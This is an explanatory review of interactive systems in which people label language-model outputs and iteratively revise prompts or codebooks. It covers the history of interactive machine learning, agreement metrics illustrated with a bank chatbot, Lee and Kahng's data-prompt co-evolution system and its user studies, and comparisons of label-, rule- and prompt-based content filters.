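# Interactive systems in which people label data and revise a model's instructions together

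## What these systems are and how they differ

In interactive labelling and revision systems, people judge a language model's outputs and use those judgements to rewrite the model's instructions. They then judge the outputs that the new instructions produce, and the cycle repeats. Typical uses are moderating an online forum, keeping a company's chatbot to its intended tasks, and sorting large collections of documents into categories that a research team has defined.

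Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Model Co-Evolution*, illustrate one round of the cycle with a bank's chatbot that should answer questions about finance and politely decline all others. A test question asks how to manage a credit score while preparing for job applications. The chatbot declines to answer, treating it as a question about employment. The person refining the chatbot marks the refusal as wrong and explains that credit scores are the bank's business, whatever else the customer mentions. A new rule to that effect is added to the chatbot's instructions. The system then reruns the cases the person judged earlier to show whether the rule worked and whether it broke anything.

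An *instruction* is the written text that tells a model how to behave or how to label. People also call it a prompt or a policy, or a *codebook* when it defines labelling categories with rules and examples for each. A *case* is one input that a person can judge, together with the model's output if there is one. A *label* is the recorded judgement, and a *rationale* is the short written reason for it. A *growing test set* consists of labelled cases kept from earlier rounds, which people use to check every later revision. A *regression* is a case that the model handled correctly before a revision but handles wrongly after it. A *co-evolution loop* is the repeated cycle of labelling, revising and testing, in which the labelled cases and the instruction shape each other. A failure leads to a new rule, which changes the outputs people see and judge next.

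Some tools that combine people with language models don't contain a co-evolution loop. In many annotation tools, people verify or correct a model's labels one at a time and the instruction stays the same, but *CALICO* (2026), a system for labelling with codebooks, lets users inspect and refine the prompts and keep successive versions. In automatic prompt optimisation, a program searches for the wording that scores best on labels fixed beforehand. *Intent-based Prompt Calibration* (2024) comes closer to a co-evolution loop, since one component generates difficult cases, another proposes new prompts, and the two refine each other until the prompt settles. However, both components are prompted language models, and a co-evolution loop needs a person who can look at a case and realise that the instruction asked for the wrong thing.

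### How a model follows an instruction

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, given all the text so far. Its behaviour therefore depends on its weights (the numbers set by training) and the text it receives. An instruction is part of that text. In a typical application, a template joins a fixed instruction to the user's input, and the model continues from the combined text. Editing the instruction can change every later answer without changing the weights.

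Labelling instructions have several parts. The prompts in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) contain information about the labels, context, source, worked examples, the query, and a closing reminder, always in that order. The experiment sends the same query under six conditions, three of which also share the same eight examples, to find out what each kind of material contributes. A person revising an instruction works with similar parts. If a label is wrong, they might need to sharpen a definition, change an example, or just give the category a better name.

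A new sentence in the instructions shifts what the model is likely to write, on the cases its author had in mind and possibly on others. The model does not execute it as a computer program executes a rule. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) warns that prompts are unintuitively sensitive to small changes in wording or structure. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a prompt asks for numerical scores, a small edit can move the whole distribution of scores, while a substantial one sometimes has no noticeable effect. One participant in that study ran the same prompt twice and got different distributions. The bank's loop ends with a rerun because reading the new rule, however carefully, does not reveal how it will affect the old cases.

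### From retraining to rewriting

Before people could steer models with written instructions, changing a model's behaviour usually meant retraining it. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a product group did this. The person responsible for the problem collected data, wrote labelling guidelines and sent out perhaps 50,000 examples for labelling. If the labels showed that the guidelines were wrong, the work began again. Otherwise a machine-learning expert chose an algorithm, engineers adjusted the model's inputs, and the group tested the result on a fraction of live traffic. One pass typically took weeks, and by the end the people who understood the labels might have moved to another team. Lee and Kahng trace the habit of separating data work from model work to this slowness, because when each round of training is slow, it makes sense to finish the labels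 before handing them over.

Researchers had been trying to shorten the cycle for years. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures and met with biochemists, who objected to particular groupings. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters and prepared a new version for the next meeting. They found this so inefficient that they built algorithms that let a person try many groupings in one sitting. This kind of work is called *interactive machine learning*, a term that Fails and Olsen introduced to human-computer interaction research in 2003 with a system called Crayons. Its users brushed over parts of an image to mark foreground and background, immediately saw how the model now divided the image, and put their next strokes where the division was wrong.

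Amershi and colleagues characterise interactive machine learning by rapid, focused and incremental updates, and they noticed that users and systems influenced each other. Students who trained a system to turn gestures into sound learned to give it cleaner examples, and some changed their goals to suit what it could learn. A professional cellist training a gesture recogniser discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Amershi and colleagues conclude that nobody can study such a system in isolation from its users. The same applies to the loops that people now run with LLMs.

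Simard and colleagues then proposed *machine teaching* as a separate discipline that aims to make the person teaching a model more productive, whereas machine-learning research tries to improve the algorithm. Their procedure already resembles the bank's loop. The teacher finds a case that the model gets wrong and adds it to the training set. If the model still cannot fit the set, the teacher either corrects a mistaken label or adds a feature, a property of the input that lets the model tell the cases apart, such as whether a web page contains the word "recipe". They also expected teachers to change their minds about what belongs in a category. Someone collecting web pages about gardening may include botanical gardens at first and later decide to exclude them. Shankar and colleagues observed something similar among people grading LLM outputs and named it *criteria drift*, the change in people's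 standards that comes from judging outputs.

With LLMs, the revision itself came down to seconds. In the workflow that *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) proposes, the codebook written for human coders also serves as the model's prompt. At least two subject experts and an LLM label the same sample of texts. The researcher then scores the LLM against the experts' labels, which are called *gold labels* because the researcher treats them as correct. If the LLM does badly, the researcher reviews its errors, rewrites the codebook, and tests the new version on the remaining texts that the experts labelled. These texts are a *held-out set*, meaning labelled cases that play no part in writing or choosing a revision. The paper applies its workflow to 27 labelling tasks from 11 datasets.

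Many users now skip hand labelling. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) describes a growing trend of writing a prompt first, reading the output and adjusting the prompt until the results look right. This is quick, but checking the results has not sped up in the same way. One practitioner told Lee and Kahng that full human review was feasible only about once a month, far less often than the team changed its prompts. Chopra and colleagues add that older interactive systems, unlike an LLM, gave users the same output each time, a list of which features mattered, and a stable boundary between categories that they could inspect and move.

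### Five design choices

Anyone who builds one of these systems must decide what people supply, who picks the cases, what each revision changes, who drafts it, and how to check it.

People most often supply labels because labels are simple to give, but they tend to want to say more. Amershi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could respond freely to an email classifier's explanations of its predictions, and they gave about 500 pieces of feedback of widely varying kinds. A rule also covers more cases than a label, since one verdict on a rule settles every case it applies to. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) therefore presents a framework, INTERVAL, in which an expert labels both. In *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users write labelling functions, which are rules that assign labels automatically, by filling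 in a specification instead of writing code.

Either the person or a program can choose the cases to label. In *active learning*, a program picks the cases whose labels are likely to improve the model most, often those on which the current model is least certain. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) has several models label the same text and uses their disagreement to decide where experts should spend their time. Lee and Kahng have an LLM write new cases that the current instruction leaves ambiguous.

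These systems differ in what a revision changes, and therefore in what the user has at the end. Most recent systems produce a text that people can read and dispute. INTERVAL instead trains a classifier, so both the rules and the classifier's weights change. The finished classifier can run in places where a large model cannot.

The systems differ in who drafts the instructions. In some, the user writes them, while in others an LLM proposes wording for the user to accept, edit or reject. *iPrOp* (Li and Klinger, 2024) aims for a middle ground between writing prompts by hand and optimising them automatically. In an experiment reported in *Promptimizer* (2025), 16 people significantly preferred a method that let them take part to one that ran without them. Because this result comes from a small group and concerns user preference, it is little help in judging which method writes better instructions.

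The final check may be the user's own reading of the outputs, a score against labels, or an *LLM judge* (a large language model that grades another model's outputs in place of a person).

| System | What people supply | Who picks the cases | What changes | Who drafts the revision | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-prompt co-evolution, Lee and Kahng | Labels, rationales, edits | An LLM writes hard cases; the user labels them | Instruction | LLM; the user decides | Growing test set, with an LLM judge the user can overrule |
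| EvalGen, Shankar and colleagues | Thumbs up or down, edits to criteria | System samples outputs | Criteria and the automatic checks that apply them | LLM | Agreement with the user's grades |
| PromptingSheet, He and colleagues | Edits to context, rules and examples | Sample of the data | Instruction and its examples | User | User's own reading |
| INTERVAL, Karamanolakis and colleagues | Labels, verdicts on candidate rules | System, by uncertainty | Labelling rules and classifier weights | System | F1 on labelled datasets |
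| DALL, Li and colleagues | Labelling functions, corrected labels | System, by active learning | Labelling functions | User, with LLM suggestions | User's review of the selected texts |
| Attune, Chopra and colleagues | Example scores, edits to criteria and rules, chat | User | Scoring rules | System | Validation set that the user builds |
| iPrOp, Li and Klinger | Assessments of competing prompts | System shows informative cases | Instruction | System | Performance metrics |

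As the last column shows, in five of the seven systems (all but INTERVAL and iPrOp) the person who steers the revisions also sets the standard, whether through labels, grades or just reading the outputs. A rising score in such a system means the outputs agree better with that person's recorded judgements. This may be exactly what the bank wants, provided those judgements match its policy. PromptingSheet gives its user no score, and only nine of the 20 people who tried it ended with more accurate labels than they started with.

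### Five measures of agreement

When a loop does produce a score, it is usually one of five, all computed by comparing the model's labels with gold labels. Suppose the bank tests its chatbot on 100 questions. A person has decided that it should refuse 20 and answer 80.

| | Chatbot refuses | Chatbot answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Should answer | 8 | 72 | 80 |
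| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of cases on which the chatbot and the person agree, (16 + 72) / 100 or 0.88. *Precision* and *recall* concern one category at a time, here refusals. Precision is the share of the chatbot's refusals that were right, 16 / 24 or 0.67. Recall is the share of the questions it should have refused that it did refuse, 16 / 20 or 0.80. The credit-score mistake lowers precision, and answering a question about football would lower recall. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73. It is low if either is low.

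Accuracy flatters a model when one category is much larger than the other. A chatbot that never refused anything would score 0.80 on these questions with a recall of zero. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.88. $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the person and the chatbot each kept their overall rate of refusal but chose at random which questions to refuse. They would both refuse 0.20 × 0.24 of the time and both answer 0.80 × 0.76 of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.656. Kappa is then 0.224 / 0.344, or 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The chatbot that never refuses has a kappa of 0. Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. If the person and the chatbot had each refused half the questions,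 the same accuracy of 0.88 would have given a kappa of 0.76, so kappas from different collections of cases are hard to compare.

None of the five measures reveals regressions. Suppose the new rule about credit scores leads the chatbot to answer six of the eight questions it had wrongly refused, but also three it had correctly refused. Accuracy rises to 0.91, precision to 0.87, F1 to 0.74 and kappa to 0.69. Recall falls to 0.65, but someone watching accuracy or F1 alone would see only an improvement. Finding the three regressions requires comparing the old and new results case by case.

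Published evaluations of LLM judges often report kappa as well as percentage agreement. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them, an expert labelled 320 responses using the same codebook that served as the LLM judge's prompt. The expert and the judge agreed on the category of evidential support for 79.7 per cent of responses, with a kappa of 0.67. They agreed less on what became of the chatbot's original claim, with a kappa of 0.54. That kappa rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", because much of the disagreement had been over how far the chatbot revised its claim. Researchers can either define such distinctions more sharply in the codebook or remove them.

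## One system from start to finish

Lee and Kahng use the bank's chatbot as the worked example for a system they built, tested on simulated users and then gave to 16 people. They called the method data-model co-evolution in 2025 and renamed it *data-prompt co-evolution* when they published it at CHI 2026, the main human-computer interaction conference. The second name is more exact because the prompt is the only part of the "model" that changes.

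### How five practitioners tested their prompts

Lee and Kahng began by interviewing five people who built LLM applications in industry. Their applications included a banking chatbot, a tool that turns plain-language questions into database queries, and a system that summarises and classifies call-centre conversations. The interviewees had two to eleven years' experience, in jobs ranging from software engineering to product management.

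The interviewees described work that never finished. Colleagues, testers or early users ran into cases nobody had foreseen, the team added a rule to the prompt, and someone quickly checked whether it helped. One interviewee had spent two months doing nothing but adjusting prompts. Accuracy went up, "but at some point we just had to settle". Most interviewees still preferred this to retraining a model because it was faster and cheaper. One had considered separate filters against misuse but put the protections into the prompt instead, because filters would have slowed every reply.

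They checked their prompts in two ways. Day to day, someone changed the prompt, read a handful of outputs and judged by feel whether the outputs were better. On one team, three developers spent an hour or two putting roughly 100 queries to the system and reading the logs, and they settled on the prompt if the results looked good. One practitioner relied on "gut feeling" between monthly human reviews. When teams wanted more confidence or had to show numbers to a client or a manager, they ran a formal evaluation, in which someone assembled a test set, labelled every output by hand and calculated metrics.

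The interviewees had clear ideas about what to test. Teams working on database queries sorted their cases into easy, medium and hard, partly to make sure that simple questions kept working. Teams with public chatbots collected irrelevant and nonsensical questions, because real users "try anything". Some clients also had prohibitions, such as never mentioning a competitor's product. But the test cases were often kept as lists in a shared document, and the teams had no routine way to save a failing case and rerun it after every edit, which is the gap the system should fill. Five interviews are too few to establish how common this gap is.

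### The five steps

On the left half of the screen, the user edits the instruction and sees a history of its versions, each with a bar showing its accuracy on the current test set. The right half shows the growing test set, with the model's old and new responses side by side, and below it a list of newly generated cases that the user has not yet judged.

A round starts in that lower list. An LLM reads the current instruction and writes inputs that the instruction probably leaves ambiguous. The target model answers them, and the user marks each answer correct or incorrect. Every labeled case moves up into the test set, including those the model got right, so the user can see if a later revision breaks them. In the bank example, the generated question is the one about credit scores and job applications, and the user marks the chatbot's refusal as incorrect.

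The system then prompts the user for a reason. The user can pick one of two rationales written by an LLM or write their own. Here the user settles on the rationale that credit scores are always the bank's business. This turns a verdict on one answer into a claim about a whole class of questions. The claim could be wrong, either because it is too broad or because the original refusal was a fluke.

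The third step, *neighbourhood probing*, tests the claim before it becomes a rule. An LLM receives the instruction, the original input, the chatbot's response and the rationale, and writes three new inputs to find out whether the failure is reproducible. The prompt requires the LLM to keep the "semantic trigger" named in the rationale and the language and tone of the original, without widening the scope. If these requirements conflict, the rationale takes priority. For the bank, the new inputs might be questions about credit scores from someone renting a flat, getting divorced or moving abroad. The user labels the chatbot's answers to all three. If the chatbot mishandles every one, the rationale describes a real pattern. If it handles some well, the user may want to make the rationale more specific.

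In the fourth step, the system uses the failed case, the rationale and the labelled neighbours to propose a change to the instruction. The change is often a single new line, such as the bank's rule about credit scores. The user can apply the line, edit it first, or write a different one.

Applying the change starts the fifth step. The failed case and its neighbours join the test set, and the system runs the new instruction on every case in it. The old labels don't always show whether the new responses are right, because a chatbot's free-text reply can be wrong in a new way each time. If the model could only answer "acceptable" or "problematic", knowing that one answer was wrong would be enough to know that the other was right. An LLM judge therefore gives each new response a provisional rating, which the user can overrule. The judge's prompt includes cases the user has already labelled, as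 examples of how this user judges. To keep the wait short, Lee and Kahng ran the judge's calls in parallel, which cut the time to judge 50 cases from 52.8 seconds with one call at a time to 3.4 seconds with 20 at once.

The accuracy bar for each version combines the user's labels, in darker shades, with the judge's ratings, in lighter ones. A user who looks only at the length of the bar is trusting the judge for the lighter part. The bar is also a poor measure of how often the chatbot errs with ordinary customers, because the system seeks out likely failures and then adds three more cases like each one it probes.

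### What the neighbours leave out

The idea of testing a model on small variations of one case is older than this system. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) gives it a formal definition. Take a case $x$ and some measure $d$ of the distance between two cases. The local decision boundary around $x$ is the set of all nearby cases $x'$ with their correct labels $y'$:

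$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

A *contrast set* is any sample from this set. A model is *contrast consistent* on it only if it labels every case in the sample correctly, which is a much stricter test than average accuracy. A model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each of four cases right, and with independent errors, would get all four right only 66 per cent of the time. According to the paper, consistency on expert-built sets should be a better guide to whether a model has grasped the task than its results on randomly chosen cases.

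Under this definition, nearby cases can have different labels, since some may lie just across the boundary where a small change in the input should change the answer. Neighbourhood probing deliberately stays on one side of that boundary, because all three neighbours keep the trigger that the user named. They can show that the chatbot wrongly refuses credit-score questions in general, but not where the new rule should stop applying. For example, suppose a customer asks for help with a cover letter for a job at a credit-scoring company. The bank's chatbot should decline, but with the new rule it may write the letter because the words "credit score" appear alongside a job application.

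*Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) presents MOCHA, a tool that looks for cases of this second kind. The user labels some texts, and MOCHA derives readable pattern rules from the labels. An LLM then writes variants of a labelled text that still match the text's rule but that the LLM would label differently. MOCHA shows the unchanged words in grey and the changed words in black, and the user accepts or rejects the suggested label. The design draws on variation theory, which holds that people learn a concept by seeing some of its features change while others stay the same.

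Gebreegziabher and colleagues illustrate the purpose with the definition of a sandwich. If someone defines it as two slices of bread with meat in between, the tool presents grilled cheese. The definition excludes it but the LLM would include it, so the person has to decide what they meant. In a lab study with 18 participants, MOCHA made labelling significantly more efficient and improved how well the model learned what users intended. MOCHA trains a classifier built from pattern rules, so the result does not show that the same cases would improve a written instruction, although they are the cases that would catch the cover letter.

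Lee and Kahng's system has two other chances to catch it. The generator bases the next round's hard cases on the revised instruction, so it might find the weakness the new rule created. The test set might also already contain a similar question that the chatbot used to decline correctly. Both depend on luck. A person running such a loop could instead write one or two cases that mention the trigger but should get the opposite answer.

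### Simulated users with fixed rules

To test parts of the system under controlled conditions, Lee and Kahng replaced the user with *personas*, simulated users whose preferences never change. The task was to moderate posts on a student forum and reviews of a restaurant. A scheme with 24 categories describes each text along four dimensions: how negative it is, whom or what it criticises, what the complaint is about, and whether its style, such as profanity or sarcasm, makes it more hurtful. Each persona has rules that turn these categories into a verdict. For example, a persona might tolerate harsh words about the food but not sarcasm about a waiter.

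This makes it possible to run the loop many times against a known standard, but it depends on assigning the right categories to each text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, assigned them with 89 per cent accuracy against human labels, so some of the verdicts the experiment treated as correct will have been wrong.

The first experiment tested the search for failures, meaning texts on which the model's output contradicts the persona. The share of valid failures was 0.635 for the system's method, compared with 0.497 and 0.031 for the two alternatives. The system has a real but moderate advantage over the stronger alternative, which is the more informative comparison because almost any method would score above 0.031.

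A second experiment tested the middle steps of the loop, in which the user writes a rationale and labels three neighbours. These steps take the user's time, and an LLM can propose a revision from the failed cases alone. Revisions made without either step raised the score for matching the persona from 0.403 to 0.428. With both steps, the score reached 0.502, about four times the gain. This is the best evidence Lee and Kahng offer for a particular part of their design, because the two versions differ only in those steps. However, they removed both steps together, so the gain might come mostly from the rationale, which states for the LLM what the persona wants, or mostly from the neighbours, which give it more labelled cases. The difference matters to users who are short of time, because a rationale takes one sentence and the neighbours require three more judgements.

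Over eight rounds of revision, the score levelled off near 0.59. More rounds of the same kind eventually stop bringing the instruction closer to the user's rules, even when the user is a persona, which has perfectly consistent preferences and never gets tired. This may happen because the generator stops finding new kinds of failure, the model doesn't reliably follow a longer list of rules, new rules undo the effect of old ones, or errors in the categories limit the score. Each cause would need a different remedy, but the curve would level off in the same way for all of them.

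Unlike the simulated personas, real users have reasons that no scheme of 24 categories covers, and their standards shift as they read (the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues described). The simulations therefore measure only how well the system recovers a standard that already exists.

### Sixteen people, two interfaces

In the user study, each of the 16 participants wrote moderation instructions with two interfaces, using one for the student forum and the other for the restaurant reviews. One interface was the full system, and the other was a baseline, a plain prompt-editing tool in which participants had to think up their own test cases. Some participants started with the full system and others with the baseline. Sessions lasted ten minutes.

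At the end of each task, the participant labelled 20 held-out texts as acceptable or problematic. Lee and Kahng then ran the participant's final instruction on the same texts with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and faster model, and compared its labels with the participant's. Two participants could disagree about every borderline post and both get a perfect score, because each instruction was scored only against that participant's own labels. This scoring method is sensible for a loop that should capture one person's policy.

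The average F1 was 0.69 with the full system and 0.56 with the baseline (p = 0.024, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 2.4 per cent of the time if the interfaces made no difference). If a participant and the model each called ten of the 20 texts problematic, an F1 of 0.56 would mean that the model misclassified about nine texts, and 0.69 about six. That is a useful improvement, but the participant would still disagree with the model on almost a third of the texts. F1 is hard to interpret without knowing how many texts each participant called problematic. If it was half, and F1 was calculated for that category, an instruction that flagged every text would have scored 0.67.

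The first version of the paper reported the same comparison with 12 participants. The averages were 0.68 and 0.58, with a p-value of 0.088, which Lee and Kahng called marginally significant. The effect had the same direction and roughly the same size in the larger sample. But the final paper mentions no planned sample size and no pre-registration (a public record, made in advance, of what a study will measure and how). If Lee and Kahng added participants because the first result narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, the final p-value of 0.024 makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. A replication with a sample size fixed in advance would be more convincing than any further analysis of these data.

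The other measures describe what people produced along the way. Those in the last four rows come from the 12-person version.

| Measure | Full system | Baseline | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the 20 held-out texts | 0.69 | 0.56 | 16 |
| Test cases, all participants together | 179 | 86 | 16 |
| Share of test cases marked incorrect at least once | 51.9% | 26.7% | 16 |
| Categories covered, out of 24 | 13.8 | 11.7 | 16 |
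| Words in the final instruction | 112.4 | 82.2 | 12 |
| Policy statements in the final instruction | 3.25 | 2.83 | 12 |
| Saved versions of the instruction | 4.08 | 3.92 | 12 |
| Held-out texts with a changed verdict | 3.9 | 3.0 | 12 |

Participants built test sets about twice as large with the full system, as expected when one click produces three more cases. The cases were also more likely to expose a failure, but the number of kinds of failure found may not have doubled, because the neighbours of a failed case are meant to reproduce its failure. Coverage is a better measure of variety, and it increased only slightly. More than twice as many cases reached about two more categories, and Lee and Kahng attribute part of that increase to the larger number of cases.

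The differences in the last three rows were not statistically significant. Participants revised their instructions about as often with either interface and ended up with a similar number of rules. Instructions written with the full system were longer because people illustrated and limited their rules. Eight of the 12 included concrete examples, compared with one of 12 with the baseline, and nine stated explicit exceptions or constraints, compared with six. The averages for changed verdicts don't show that four of the 12 baseline participants wrote final instructions that changed none of the model's 20 verdicts compared with the default instruction they had started from, while everyone using the full system changed at least one. The baseline's plain editor gave those four little chance of noticing that their work had made no difference on these texts.

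Participants liked the full system better. In the 12-person version of the study, ten gave it a six or seven out of seven for adapting to their preferences and criteria, while two rated the baseline that high. They were also more confident that the model would behave as they intended. In both versions, the two interfaces had similar ratings for ease of use and sense of control, and the baseline was slightly easier to learn. Lee and Kahng had expected the baseline to score higher on control because the full system makes so many suggestions, but its average was slightly lower (5.31 against 5.94 with 16 participants).

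They also checked whether practice could explain the results. Participants did slightly but not significantly better on their first task than on their second (p = 0.31), and the full system's advantage did not depend significantly on which interface came first (p = 0.74). These tests gave no sign that practice produced the result, though with only 16 people they would miss all but large effects of order.

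### Which part deserves the credit

The full system generates hard cases, suggests rationales, writes neighbours, drafts revisions and rates the new responses, while the baseline does none of this. The study is therefore evidence that these features help in combination, but it doesn't show which of them matter. A plain editor with a button for generating test cases might have done just as well. It's also possible that most of the gain came from the drafted revisions, because an LLM writes clearer rules than a person in a hurry. The simulations narrow this down a little by showing that rationales and neighbours together improve revisions for a persona. To decide which features to build, a team with limited time would need a study with several baselines, each with one feature missing.

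A harder problem is that participants labelled the 20 held-out texts after working with each interface. Someone who has just read generated posts and approved an LLM's rationales may have started to judge posts by those rationales. Their labels would then agree better with the instruction even if it captured little of what they had wanted at the outset. Some of this change could be a benefit. Participants said that seeing varied examples of criticism helped them set more detailed standards, and a moderator who has thought about borderline posts may well have a better policy than one who hasn't. But a higher F1 doesn't show how much of the gain came from participants changing their judgements to fit the instruction. Having participants label the same texts before they used either interface, and again afterwards, would have shown how far their judgements had moved.

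The session is also far shorter than the work the interviewees described. Ten minutes is enough time to write a few rules and collect about a dozen cases, but not for the rules to start contradicting one another, the test set to become a burden, or the user to forget why they added a case.

Lee and Kahng acknowledge several of these scaling problems. The system derives rules from single failures and cannot resolve conflicts between those rules. One participant pointed out that the test set can only grow, and wanted to hide cases whose responses no longer changed. Hiding them would make the screen easier to read, but the system should keep running them, because a case that has been stable for ten revisions can still fail at the eleventh.

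Some participants also found the generated cases too similar, which weakens the first step because the loop can only fix failures that its test cases reveal. The choice between "correct" and "incorrect" was awkward for borderline posts, and Lee and Kahng suggest adding a "maybe" that could prompt a request for clarification. This would preserve information that the system now loses by giving a forced verdict on a borderline post the same weight in the test set as a clear one. Another participant found the judge's ratings often right but occasionally clouded, and worried that "some users might give up on thinking for themselves and just automate it".

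The study also covers only people working alone on a task with two possible answers. Lee and Kahng think the method could extend to summaries or creative writing, where users might need to supply scoring criteria or model answers. They expect teams to be harder, because several people have to share a test set and agree on what belongs in it. The bank's chatbot is the running example, but it differs from what the study tested because it replies in free text and presumably has more than one person responsible for policy.

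Nobody can now repeat the study exactly. The system used Gemini 2.5 Flash for most of its help, including generating cases and drafting revisions, while the smaller 2.5 Flash Lite produced the verdicts. In September 2026 Google (2026) restricted the 2.5 models to people who had used them before. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), requests for 2.5 Flash have gone to a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, since 1 December, while 2.5 Flash-Lite remains available. The newer model may well write better cases and clearer rules, which could help users of either interface. The switch also affects other chatbots that ran on 2.5 Flash. Their replies may have changed even if nobody edited the instructions, and a team that had kept a growing test set could check by rerunning it.

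## Starting with labels, rules or a written prompt

Lee and Kahng's participants began with a default instruction and improved it. Someone building a system from scratch has to decide whether to start with labels, rules or a written prompt. The bank's team could collect 100 customer questions and mark which ones the chatbot should answer. It could list words such as "mortgage" and "overdraft" that identify a question as financial. Or it could write "answer questions about finance and politely decline all others". Writing the prompt is appealing because it takes a minute and immediately gives the team outputs to look at.

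### Three filters, 15 minutes each

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people with no programming experience try all three approaches. The participants, mostly undergraduates, imagined that their videos about gun control had gone viral and that they needed a filter to remove unwanted comments. The comments came from a political YouTube channel. Each participant first marked 100 of them "keep" or "remove", and those labels became that person's test set. They then had 15 minutes to build a filter with each of the three systems, in random order.

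With the labelling system, participants labelled more comments, and a small classifier learned from their labels. With the rule system, they wrote rules that combined lists of words. A rule might remove any comment that contained both an insult and the name of a political party, unless it mentioned gun rights. With the prompt system, they described a kind of unwanted comment in ordinary language, with optional examples, and GPT-4 flagged the comments that matched the description.

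The prompt filters had the highest F1 throughout. The table shows how far above or below the other two systems they scored on average.

| Prompt system compared with | F1, 5 min | F1, 10 min | F1, 15 min | Recall, 15 min | Precision, 15 min | Accuracy, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling system | +0.159 | +0.159 | +0.141 | +0.205 | +0.074 | −0.003 |
| Rule system | +0.155 | +0.133 | +0.105 | +0.232 | −0.023 | +0.001 |

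The differences in F1 and recall were statistically significant, but those in precision and accuracy at 15 minutes were not. On average, people writing prompts came within 5 per cent of their peak F1 in about five minutes. The rule filters kept improving and had closed about a third of the gap by the end. Fifteen minutes is too short to tell whether they would have caught up.

The prompt filters had higher recall than the rule system but the same accuracy. Participants wanted to remove 35 of the 100 test comments on average, so the recall advantage of 0.232 means the prompt filters caught about eight more unwanted comments. For accuracy to stay the same, they must also have removed about eight more comments that participants wanted to keep. This trade raises F1 because F1 doesn't count comments that a filter correctly leaves alone. Some participants liked the trade too, since they wouldn't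 miss a few harmless comments. Others worried about an echo chamber and would rather put up with some abuse.

### Why precision stalled

The precision of the prompt filters rose slightly in the first two minutes, dipped and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues noticed that participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comment rather than do the harder work of narrowing existing ones. The system checked comments against each description separately and removed any comment that matched at least one. Adding a description could therefore raise recall, but it could not restore a comment that an earlier description had wrongly removed.

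Participants who did try to narrow a description often failed. One could not get GPT-4 to distinguish mild insults from attacks that might do harm, and another could not get it to separate threats from ordinary uses of "shoot" and "kill". One filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and the participant who wrote it could only guess why. Filters sometimes let through an unwanted comment even after people had pasted it into the prompt as an example. GPT-4 also saw the comments without the video, so it had little basis for judging which ones were "irrelevant".

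Several participants used the prompt system as if it were the rule or label system. They listed forbidden words in the prompt, hoping that GPT-4 would catch misspellings of those words but generalise no further, or they filled the prompt with labelled examples.

When participants ranked the three systems for use in real life, no system was significantly more popular than another. Labelling felt the least demanding and suited people who could recognise an unwanted comment but not define it. It frustrated those who already had a criterion in mind, such as removing calls for violence, and could not find enough comments to label. Participants found prompts easier for broad, well-defined preferences and rules better for a particular topic, such as a bombing that someone could not bear to read about. People also had less unpleasant material to read when writing prompts. They looked at an average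 of 53 comments, compared with 133 for labels and 127 for rules.

The experiment compares three complete systems, so it can't isolate the effect of the input. The labels trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method, while the prompts used GPT-4. Labels might do better if an LLM turned them into a prompt, as in *Promptimizer*. There, 16 people labelled 20 comments each, and an LLM used the labels to write a filter. Three rounds of guided revision raised the average F1 from 0.710 to 0.756. Recall rose from 0.507 to 0.599, while precision barely changed, from 0.711 to 0.717, much as it had for Wang's participants. These figures need some caution, because F1 cannot exceed the average of precision and recall, which is 0.609 before revision and 0.658 after. At least one of the three measures must have been calculated differently or contain an error. The *Promptimizer* experiment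 also had no group that started without labels, so it cannot show how much the 20 labels helped.

### Revising without labels

Wang's participants judged 100 comments before they wrote a prompt. A study by He and colleagues examined what happens when people skip that step, which the researchers call "prompting in the dark". The 20 participants, nearly all graduate students, wrote prompts for GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Working in a spreadsheet, they described the task, wrote rules for each rating and could add examples. GPT-4o then rated a sample of tweets, and the participants read the results and revised the prompt. They did this at least four times. They rated 50 tweets by hand only afterwards, and the researchers used those ratings to score every version of the prompt.

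The task was highly subjective. Agreement between participants' ratings was low, with an average kappa of only 0.249, so a prompt had to convey one person's standard to succeed. The table gives both accuracy and mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the model's rating and the participant's. Lower error is better, and a miss of two points counts four times as much as a miss of one.

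| Version of the prompt | Accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.542 | 0.782 |
| First revision | 0.536 | 0.795 |
| Second revision | 0.542 | 0.833 |
| Third revision | 0.549 | 0.823 |
| Fourth revision | 0.553 | 0.810 |
| End of session | 0.546 | 0.815 |

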